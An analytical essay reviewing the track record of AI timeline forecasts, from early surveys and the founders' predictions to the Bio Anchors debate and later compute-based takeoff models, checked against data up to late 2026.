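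Ordinary researchers may never have been as hopeful as the famous ones. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give lower percentages for the same poll, but these add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people.) Michie added that such forecasts had no objective basis.

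Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's poll of computer scientists, 50 years, was further away than the median in almost every survey since. The poll also has far more respondents than there are other known predictions from before 1980, so the famous optimists may be the outliers. When Grace wrote, nearly three quarters of the answers could still have been right. The 50-year answers expired in 2022, so about 59% of all the answers have now proved too early if the standard is AGI. It would still be hard to call the median a bad forecast, because "intelligence at the adult human level" is vague enough that some people would say AI reached it within a few years of 2022.

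By 2006, the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, many people had become very pessimistic about human-level AI. Organisers of that year's anniversary conference asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 41% were for more than 50 years and another 41% for never. The audience included students and theorists as well as leading AI researchers, so this was not a poll of the field. It is also too early to say that most of the answers were wrong.

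A smaller survey from 2009 included a milestone that AI has since passed. Müller and Bostrom report that 21 people at a conference on AGI gave a median date of 2030 for an even chance of AI passing a third-grade exam, meant for nine-year-olds. They gave 2040 for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation, and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. Systems that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 could surely pass a third-grade exam, so AI reached that milestone at least five years before the median date. This is not very surprising by itself, since the respondents gave an even chance of it happening before 2030, but their forecast missed in the opposite direction from the founders'.

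Müller and Bostrom's survey, in 2012 and 2013, drew 170 replies from 549 invitations. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would exist by 2022, and a 50% chance that they would exist by 2040. Respondents also chose which research approaches they thought might contribute most, which bears directly on whether forecasters allowed for new inventions. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%), while 32.5% chose methods that were completely unknown at the time.

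So many of these people had future inventions in mind, even if they could not name them, but it is unclear whether they allowed enough for them. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, which suggests that people did not base their dates on a detailed view of the remaining research.

### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

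*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in the 95 predictions with timelines in the database described earlier. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled the database from the literature for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Stuart Armstrong then reduced each prediction to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the stated year if someone gave one with a 50% probability. Armstrong did not adjust dates for AI slightly below or far above human level. Some entries required judgment, since "during this century" could be a range or a deadline.

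The resulting dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 years when those beyond 2100 are excluded. But many were a similar number of years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

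Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates, which seems right. Forecasts have to bunch somewhere, so finding a third of them in one ten-year band is not that striking. Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 failed predictions showed the same cluster. This comparison is less damning than it sounds, because only predictions with fairly short horizons could have failed by then.

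Their most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", not whether the forecaster was an expert. The label included experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who cited experts. Exactly 62 entries carried it, including one for Darrach, the *Life* journalist. Good, Moravec and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding over the coding. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the original finding, so people who cite it for that finding repeat the error.

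When Armstrong redid the analysis by occupation, the groups did differ. Among researchers working directly on AGI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, and the differences don't show who was more accurate.

Some of the predictions in the sample also aren't independent of one another. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the research group removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeated predictions by the same person and entries that were not about general AI, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from three sources: five of the earliest AI scientists, 18 futurists who had mostly met on the same mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The futurists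 were friends who had argued about AI for years, so their forecasts weren't independent. If the correlation among their errors were 0.3, an illustrative figure, the formula given earlier would make their predictions worth about three independent ones.

People who volunteer a prediction in public also seem to choose earlier dates. AI Impacts compared the dataset with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later, though there was little difference in about half the comparisons.

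The cleaned data do support the usual story about the founders in one respect. Six predictions from before 1980 all fell below the overall median of 30 years ahead. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Forecasters from 1980 to 2000 and those after 2000 placed AI about equally far ahead of their own time. Across individual predictions, the correlation between the year of writing and the number of years to AI was only 0.13. Expected dates thus moved later by roughly one year for each year that passed.

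### Forecasts from hardware and forecasts from ideas

Simon, Newell and Minsky based their dates on how fast ideas were arriving. A later group instead estimated how much computing the brain does, extended the trend in computer speed, and predicted human-level AI for the year when computers would match that amount. The dataset has only three predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and Muehlhauser reports that all three used this method.

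In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Ten years later, Moravec raised the estimate about tenfold and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. Supercomputers passed the original figure in the early 2000s, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010, so the hardware forecast was good and the mistake was expecting intelligence to follow from the hardware.

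Armstrong and Sotala object to that step in general. A forecast of this kind treats AI as a matter of grind, which is valid only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed, and forecasters often don't show this. Someone who dates AI by hardware alone assumes that researchers will have invented whatever software is necessary by the time the computers are ready, which is quite a generous assumption about how much they will achieve.

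The inventor Ray Kurzweil has the best-documented record in this group. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) extends exponential trends in computing and makes many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them, counting anything that had come true by 2011. Of 531 judgments, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were unclear. Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive given how specific the statements were. Kurzweil rated his own predictions much higher, counting 102 out of 108 as correct in one review and 127 out of 147 in another, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend trusting the trends more than his judgment. His main AI forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is not due for another three years.

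| Forecast | Main basis | Date | Error by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | Ideas | 1967 | 30 years too early |
| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do | Ideas | 1980 | At least 46 years too early |
| Good, 1962: machines that design better machines and transform science | Ideas, then money | 1978 | At least 48 years too early |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | Ideas | About 1997 | At least 29 years too early |
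| Moravec, 1988: supercomputer matching the brain | Hardware | 2010 | At least 16 years too early, if read as a date for AI |
| Kurzweil: Turing test | Hardware | 2029 | Not yet due |

The hardware forecasts look better, but mostly because people made them later. Among predictions made before 2000, AI Impacts found a median date of 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists, but the researchers had mostly written much earlier. A 30-year forecast made in 1960 has already failed, while one made in 1999 still has until 2029. The hardware method does have the advantage that we can check its input separately from its conclusion, as with Moravec. We can't do that with Simon's sense of how fast research was moving.

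### Why the founders were wrong

The founders' dates don't show whether they overrated human ingenuity or the effort that would go into the field. In 1966 an official committee reported that machine translation had produced no useful general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding. Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on the limits of simple neural networks, and funding for that approach almost disappeared. After a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973, Britain stopped supporting AI research in all but two universities. If the founders had expected funding to grow steadily, part of their error was about budgets. How large a part is unclear, since Nils Nilsson, in a history of the field that Muehlhauser cites, describes 1975 to 1985 as a boom in which overall funding held up. Apart from Good's estimate of cost, the founders said almost nothing in their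 forecasts about the resources they expected.

A rough version of the substitution test is possible for chess. By 1997, programmers had worked on the problem for four decades instead of one, and they had far faster computers than Simon and Newell could have expected by 1967. Simon and Newell would have been more confident in their forecast if they had assumed that much time and computing power, so they almost certainly underestimated how hard the problem was. They also misjudged what solving it would mean. Many early researchers believed that a great chess program would reveal the core of human thought, but Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of moves.

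Underestimating the difficulty of human-level AI could hide an underestimate of how quickly researchers would come up with new ideas. Suppose a founder of the field thought human-level AI needed ten important ideas and that researchers would have one every two years. The founder would have predicted it in 20 years. If it really needed 100 ideas and researchers had one a year, it would take a century. The prediction would be 80 years too early, even though the founder had underestimated the rate of new ideas by half.

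## The argument that forecasts leave out invention, and the replies

The founders counted on ideas that did not come in time. A forecaster can try to avoid that mistake by relying on as few new ideas as possible. This means taking an existing method, estimating how much compute it would need to reach human level, and working out when someone will be able to afford that much. Cotra did roughly this in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors because it estimated the compute from comparisons with brains and evolution. The report's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2052.

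Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected that forecasts like this leave out the people who are looking for a better method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation that became MIRI, wrote the essay as a dialogue with imaginary opponents, including an imaginary Open Philanthropy. Without the dialogue, the argument is roughly this:

1. The compute needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building it.
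2. Knowledge mostly accumulates, so the compute needed falls over time.
3. Researchers want the cheapest and earliest route, and will switch if they find a better one.
4. Thirty years is long enough for a busy field to find one.
5. So if the present approach would reach AGI only in the 2050s, another approach will probably get there first.
6. If the present approach gets there much sooner, the forecast of the 2050s was wrong anyway.
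7. Either way, AGI probably comes before the 2050s.

The evidence for step 4 is that AI researchers had already changed their methods several times. Early chess programs searched through possible moves and needed no training. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, learned from a lot of data, but it averaged 107 separate models because nobody knew how to make a single large model perform much better. Within a few years researchers were training large neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps that reduce its errors. Yudkowsky doesn't think most people could have predicted gradient descent. But if someone in 2006 had estimated that AGI would take 10⁴³ operations, by adding up all the computation in the evolution of brains, it would have been a safe bet that researchers would find a method that needed fewer.

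Cotra allowed for some invention by assuming that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong way to allow for it, because it treats every new idea as only reducing the compute that older methods need. The assumption implies that people using the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go player with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. That is hard to believe, since researchers in 2006 could barely train a network with more than a few layers.

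In *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) imagines a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the Moon. Extrapolating the length of ships from 1858 gives a date of 2052, but people reached space in 1961, in a small capsule on top of a rocket. Alexander picked the numbers to produce 2052, so the example illustrates the kind of error and not its likely size.

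### What the conclusion depends on

Yudkowsky's point amounts to saying that

date of AGI = the earlier of (date the present approach gets there, date another approach gets there).

The earlier of two dates can't be later than either of them, so a forecast that correctly dates the present approach can only be right or too late. In terms of probabilities, if the present approach has a chance p of succeeding by 2050, and all other approaches together have an independent chance q, then

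chance of AGI by 2050 = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p at 50% and q at 30%, this comes to 65%. Someone who left out q would have said 50%.

The size of q depends on how many undiscovered methods there are and how quickly people find them. If ten lines of research each have an independent 5% chance of producing a better method by 2050, the chance that at least one does is 40%. With only two such lines, it is about 10%. Nobody can count methods that haven't been invented, but Yudkowsky thinks there are plenty because the brain is an inefficient computer. It is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, and its neurons are so slow that they can perform only about 100 sequential steps during a quick act of perception. This is a decent reason to think that much more efficient designs are possible, but it is very weak evidence about whether people will find one by 2040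 or by 2140. Yudkowsky admits to knowing far less about the speed of discovery than about what is possible.

The argument therefore implies that AI will arrive earlier than forecast, but not when. Yudkowsky declined to name a median year, though he acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to imply one well before 2050. His imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that even the direction doesn't follow, because if the present approach might not work at all, what it would require isn't an upper limit on anything. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and retreats to two separate claims: Cotra's estimate tells us very little, and on his own view of AI its dates are too late. In the discussion of a later post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", followed, for anyone who insisted on a direction,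 by "your timelines are too long".

Leaving out new methods is certain to make a forecast too pessimistic only if p is right, and in 1965 it wouldn't have been. Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The either-or argument implies that his forecast should have been even earlier, because researchers would either build the machine with the methods he had in mind or find better ones sooner. But the methods of 1965 didn't work, and 35 years of looking for better ones wasn't enough. If the true p was 10% and q was 30%, the chance of success by 2000 was 37%, so a forecaster who assumed that p was 50% would have been too optimistic even without counting new methods.

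The argument works better against a different forecaster of the same period. Yudkowsky suggests that, with the knowledge of 1960, the least compute-intensive way to get AGI from an unlimited computer might have been an enormous evolutionary contest between programs, at 10⁴³ operations. That much compute is still unavailable, and AI has advanced a great deal without it. So the argument works against a forecast based on a method that needs a lot of compute and would probably succeed, but not against one based on a method that needs little and might fail. Bio Anchors was between the two, because its central compute estimates were very high by the standards of 2020, but nobody knew whether that much would be enough.

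### Cotra's and Karnofsky's defence

Cotra had already considered the either-or argument. Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, quotes the report's statement that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken that route "or any cheaper route". Cotra recognised that this alone would make the report's probabilities too low, but thought that other simplifications tended to make them too high, and treated the result as a rough central estimate. Cotra expected the model to overestimate the chances of transformative AI for dates as soon as 2025, because data, testing or regulation could delay it even if the compute was affordable. For dates around 2075, the model would underestimate them, because people would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

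So the report did consider invention. Cotra weighed it against the likely obstacles and judged that the two roughly balanced, which is much harder to criticise than leaving invention out.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended compute estimates as a way to put loose limits on when transformative AI will arrive. He gave it at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He agreed that a breakthrough could bring it much sooner, but saw no particular reason to expect a completely new paradigm within 15 years, which directly challenges step 4. In the reply to Yudkowsky, he pointed out that deep learning had been the main source of AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and suggested that methods changed more often before 2012 because they weren't getting very far.

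One detail of Karnofsky's reasoning does suggest a bias towards late dates. He would have been mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics, he writes, that would mean giving it a 60 to 65% chance, but he gave it only 50% because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof. Cotra had the same inclination to a lesser degree. This kind of adjustment makes forecasts later regardless of what the forecaster thinks of researchers' inventiveness.

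### Has the paradigm changed?

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged that the kind of paradigm change Yudkowsky described had not occurred. AI had improved through larger data centres and through algorithmic gains that researchers could still express as a multiple of compute. Cotra's date was too late mainly because the assumed rate of ordinary algorithmic progress was too low. Alexander nevertheless thought Yudkowsky's either-or reasoning was "basically on the mark". Timelines had become shorter, and the first alternative, that deep learning would pay off quickly, had come true.

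This seems too generous. AGI hasn't arrived, so we can only say that people now expect it sooner. The claim about invention, in step 5, concerns what would happen if deep learning were slow. It wasn't slow, so the claim remains untested. Step 6 covers what did happen, but the argument gives no reason to think that case was likely, and Yudkowsky doubted it. In 2021 he guessed that the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of the time, would level off at about what one would expect of GPT-4. In a December 2022 post, quoted by a participant in the 2025 discussion, he guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly" long from there. ChatGPT had just been released. Today's models are far better than GPT-4, although developers have also changed how they train them.

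A February 2026 rejoinder to Alexander argued that something like a paradigm shift had happened after all. Since 2024, models have been able to do better by using more computation while they work on an answer, known as test-time compute. Earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times the training compute of the last. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. Alexander had considered test-time compute and thought it too small a change to count. Others replied that the gain was largely a one-off, because a model that works on a problem for long enough costs more than a person.

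How much this matters depends on what counts as a new paradigm, and Yudkowsky used a broad definition. He wrote that even an improvement within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut the compute needed by more than half every two years. His example was mixture-of-experts, a way of building a large network out of smaller parts. He didn't expect it to succeed, but many leading models now use it. By the figures in Alexander's review, algorithmic progress has been cutting the compute needed by about two thirds every year, well above Yudkowsky's threshold. But changing one number in Cotra's model would have accounted for progress at that rate, so the complaint that forecasters can't treat new ideas as making old methods more efficient looks much weaker.

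The rejoinder also defended Yudkowsky's more basic objection that combining several guesses doesn't help if the guesses have no connection to the answer. When someone multiplies five numbers, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power √5). This stops working if one of the numbers could be wrong by a factor of a billion, and Cotra's estimates of the compute needed ran from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations. Alexander replies that the extremes cancel out and that the most plausible estimate gives nearly the same date by itself, but this is reassuring only if we have an independent reason to trust that middle estimate.

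Others in the same circles had expected AI much sooner than Cotra did. Yudkowsky's 2025 post accused Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford of promoting timelines that were far too long. Replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord listed the median dates for AGI that eight staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had given in 2017. They were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight were 2035 or earlier, though the staff gave them three years before Bio Anchors and had less evidence about deep learning than Cotra did.

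### Do ideas follow hardware?

Yudkowsky treats knowledge and computing power as separate causes of progress, but the economist Robin Hanson has suggested that they may not be separate. Researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to explore most of them. As hardware improves, they can try more of these ideas, and some beat the best existing method. If so, algorithmic progress is largely a delayed effect of better hardware, and a forecaster who predicts hardware correctly hardly needs a separate allowance for human ingenuity.

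The researcher Carl Shulman made a related argument in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He reasoned that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI and human labour by only a few, so compute probably accounts for more of the progress, especially if it is credited with the algorithms it made possible. Vanessa Kosoy objected that no sensible amount of extra compute would let the chatbots of the 1960s compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm benefits from more compute only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly raise that point. On Xu's account, most of the improvement still comes from compute, even though the improvement depends on the new algorithm too.

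Much of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If GPT-3 needed both a new network design and many chips, removing either would have lost most of the gain, so it is fairly arbitrary which one we credit. For forecasting, it matters more how long researchers take to find the ideas once the hardware is available. The Netflix Prize suggests that there can be a delay, though in that case it lasted only a few years. The winners had enough compute to train 107 models but no good way to use it all on one.

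If delays are usually that short, Hanson's view removes much of the support for step 5, because researchers would rarely find a method that needs much less compute long before they had the hardware to discover it. A forecast that missed an algorithm would then have predicted too late a date mainly because the forecaster underestimated compute. If delays are sometimes decades long, as the founders' experience suggests, forecasters can't date AGI from hardware alone and must also guess when the ideas will arrive.

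### Asking researchers how far they have come

Hanson's own timeline comes from a method that includes invention automatically. He asked AI researchers he knew how far their subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. Whatever people had invented in those years would be part of their answer. The typical answer was 5 to 10%, at a steady pace. Hanson then extended the line:

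years needed = 20 / fraction of the distance covered.

This gives 400 years for an answer of 5% and 200 years for 10%. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson concluded that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. AI Impacts applied the same method to Hanson's answers and to a larger survey of AI researchers from 2016, with very different results:

| Respondents | Years to human level |
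|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey, 2012–2017 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, people with at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, answers about machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 32 |

Part of the reason is that dividing by a small percentage magnifies differences of opinion, so changing an answer from 5% to 10% removes two centuries from the forecast. The respondents also had different periods in view. Hanson's acquaintances were a small convenience sample, and many of them looked back over two decades that were mostly before the deep learning boom. A researcher who joined in 2011 had seen little except the boom. If that person thought their subfield had covered 10% of the distance in five years, the method would give 50 years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress was speeding up, compared with 44% of Hanson's.

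Even with a perfect sample, extrapolating in a straight line would be a mistake, because progress over those 20 years depended on inputs that were growing exponentially. The compute available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in that time. Another 372 years at that rate would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶. A more careful calculation, based on economic growth and the falling price of chips, gives 10⁵³. Starting from the 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, this means 10⁷⁶ operations for a single model, or 10³⁵ times Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution. Hardware couldn't physically improve for that long, but the result shows how much effort the method implies AGI will need. Hanson can't easily reply that compute contributes very little to progress while also holding that ideas follow hardware.

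More likely, people report small percentages until quite late. A dollar growing at 10% a year takes 217 years to become $1 billion and only another 24 to become $10 billion. Someone who had $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, and extrapolated in a straight line would expect to wait almost 2,000 more years. Researchers who judge progress by how close AI feels to human ability may make the same mistake. If so, Hanson's method will give dates that are too late even though it counts every past invention.

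### Obstacles nobody foresaw

Forecasters who adjust for unknown insights should also adjust for unknown obstacles. Moravec's 1988 forecast shows how the two can arrive together. He estimated the compute needed to run a brain, but had no reason to include a long, compute-intensive training phase, because the AI of the time hardly used one. Deep learning, the breakthrough that followed, needs enormous amounts of training. A computer doing Moravec's ten trillion operations a second would take about 300 years to train GPT-3, which is far from AGI. New knowledge can only lower the true minimum requirements for AGI, as step 2 says, but it can also show that a forecaster's estimate of those requirements was far too low.

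Alexander's 2022 review made much the same objection to Yudkowsky, that deep learning might not be able to produce AGI and the world would then have to wait, possibly for a very long time, for the right insight. Cotra gave about a 10% chance that, with the ideas of 2020, no amount of compute would be enough. Yudkowsky makes a similar correction, moving his own timelines somewhat later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed.

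Training data was the obstacle people raised most often at the time. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply called it lucky that GPT-3 could learn by predicting the next word, because people had already written a vast amount of text. Many other abilities had no such supply, and it wasn't clear what the right data would look like. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend $1 billion hiring 2,000 professionals for five years to create data and practice environments. Spending has since eased this shortage considerably for mathematics and programming, but much less for work that calls for judgment.

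## Compute-based forecasts checked against later data

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether a forecast like Bio Anchors can allow for invention at all. Later data can help with the narrower question of how good Cotra's numbers were. Unlike the founders of AI, Cotra published a model with separate inputs for money, chips and algorithms, so we can run the substitution test on it.

### How Bio Anchors works

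Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, began by asking how much training compute transformative AI would need with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra made six estimates from biology and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* sets out the results:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
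| Short-horizon network | A network that does as much computation as a brain, learning from short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same computation, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

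The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

The three network anchors have most of the weight. They share a formula, which in simplified form is

training compute = F × H × N.

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶ operations, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. N is how many such stretches of data training requires. It grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. Cotra expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than a brain has synapses.

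The horizon H varies the most. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might wait years for it. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty. The medium-horizon anchor covers horizons from about 17 minutes to 12 days. Its median corresponds to a horizon of about nine hours and 10¹⁴ stretches of data, since 10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴ seconds) × 10¹⁴ is 3 × 10³⁴.

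The other half of the model estimates what an AI project could afford. Cotra assumed that:

- the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP;
- the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold improvement;
- better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years or so, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

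Together these give the effective compute available each year. The chance of transformative AI by that year is the probability that the compute required is below that amount. This came to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median of 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### The weak input

Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their baseline was AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success in 2012 helped set off the deep learning boom. They retrained later open-source networks until each matched AlexNet's original performance on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had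 therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year.

The evidence covered six models and one task. Cotra also cited software for a type of optimisation problem, where the time needed on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for two decades. Another source Cotra cited was a 2013 study by Grace of six areas of computing, which a colleague summarised as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

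Cotra then lowered the rate from 1.7 times a year to about 1.3, for sensible reasons. Image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score, which many researchers were trying to improve directly. Nobody could do this for transformative AI, which didn't exist, so gains would have to come through substitutes such as better language models. Transformative AI might also need progress on several separate problems at once.

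Later estimates for leading AI models are near 3, so the adjustment went in the wrong direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this happened because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019 and researchers had already made the obvious savings on it, while much more was left to improve at the frontier. Some of the threefold figure may come from data and scale rather than new ideas.

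Cotra wrote that "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of the four main components. When she posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many inputs were uncertain, but readers mostly remembered the forecast date.

The cap on algorithmic progress has attracted less attention than the rate, although it may be the clearer case of underrating research. For the medium-horizon anchor, which had the most weight, Cotra allowed a total improvement of about a thousandfold between 2020 and 2100. If the later estimates of threefold improvement a year are right, researchers had roughly reached that limit by the end of 2026, after a little over six years.

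### Davidson adds AI-assisted research

Bio Anchors assumed algorithms would improve at a steady rate however good AI became, which left out the research feedback loop. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model of "takeoff speeds" that included it. In his model, progress in algorithms and chips depended on the amount of research effort, which could come from people or from AI.

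The model therefore has to include estimates of what AI can do before it can do everything. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Between those two levels, AI does a growing share of the research. Davidson guessed that once AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the whole economy, it would speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.3, or perhaps 1.8 if research turned out to be easier to automate than other work. In simulations, AI's contribution to research made progress from 20% to 100% about two and a half times as fast. Investment also rises sharply in the model once people see what AI can do.

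According to Alexander, these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. So on Davidson's assumptions, a forecaster who ignored AI's help with research, and the money it would attract, would predict a date about ten years too late. This is a model estimate, though, and it can't explain why AI progress exceeded Cotra's growth rates between 2020 and 2025, when AI contributed little to its own development.

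### Croxton's two changes

In February 2025 Croxton updated Davidson's model with newer data. The original settings gave full automation of the economy in about 2040, and the update gave about 2030. Alexander describes this as the result of putting in Epoch AI's growth figures. That is only about half right, because Croxton changed two things:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
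|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of what AI could already automate only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The figure of 2030 is the average of three scenarios that Croxton built afterwards. The central scenario allowed for slower growth as training runs became more expensive, and gave 2027 or 2028. The conservative one gave 2035. The aggressive one gave the end of 2026, which is less than a month away, and AI is nowhere near automating every task.

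The new growth rates come from measurements by Epoch AI, which had found that training compute was growing four to five times a year and algorithmic efficiency about three times. That gives combined growth of about 12 times a year, compared with the 2.5 times implied by Davidson's settings.

The other change rests much more on judgment. Croxton guessed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. These systems had used roughly 10²⁷ operations of effective compute. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, full automation would therefore take about 2 × 10³² operations, 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10³⁶. Croxton pointed to tests in which models matched researchers who had a few hours to work,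 but admitted that the percentage was hard to ground in data. The conservative scenario starts from 1% and assumes a larger increase from there, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵.

This change alone moves the date by eight years, compared with about five for the growth rates. It implies that the goal was closer than Davidson thought, not that researchers were approaching it faster. It could still count as underrating research, if people had found a way to build useful AI with less compute than anyone expected. But it could equally mean that the 10³⁶ figure was never a good guess.

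Croxton also had to explain why algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research input yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Croxton kept the 1.25 and raised the growth of research input from about 18% a year to 140%, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. This attributes all of the unexpected improvement to research effort and none to human ingenuity. Croxton had some evidence for keeping the 1.25, but chose the growth in input to match the threefold improvement, so we can't tell from the update which of the two Davidson had underestimated.

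### The substitution test

GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and the middle of Cotra's distribution is near 10³⁵. The gap is 12 orders of magnitude, so

years to cross it = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute).

Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and that it grew by a factor of 10.7. The faster rate shortens the crossing from about 22 years to about 12. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress, from a factor of 1.3 a year to 3, raises total growth to a factor of 8.3, and the crossing then takes 13 years. Alexander concludes that this estimate caused nearly all of the forecast's error.

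Croxton's figures for the same comparison are 2.5 and 12, and they give a different answer:

| | Alexander's figures | Croxton's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth per year | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Actual growth per year | 10.7 | 12 |
| Years to cross, as forecast | 22 | 30 |
| Years, correcting only compute | 18 | 17 |
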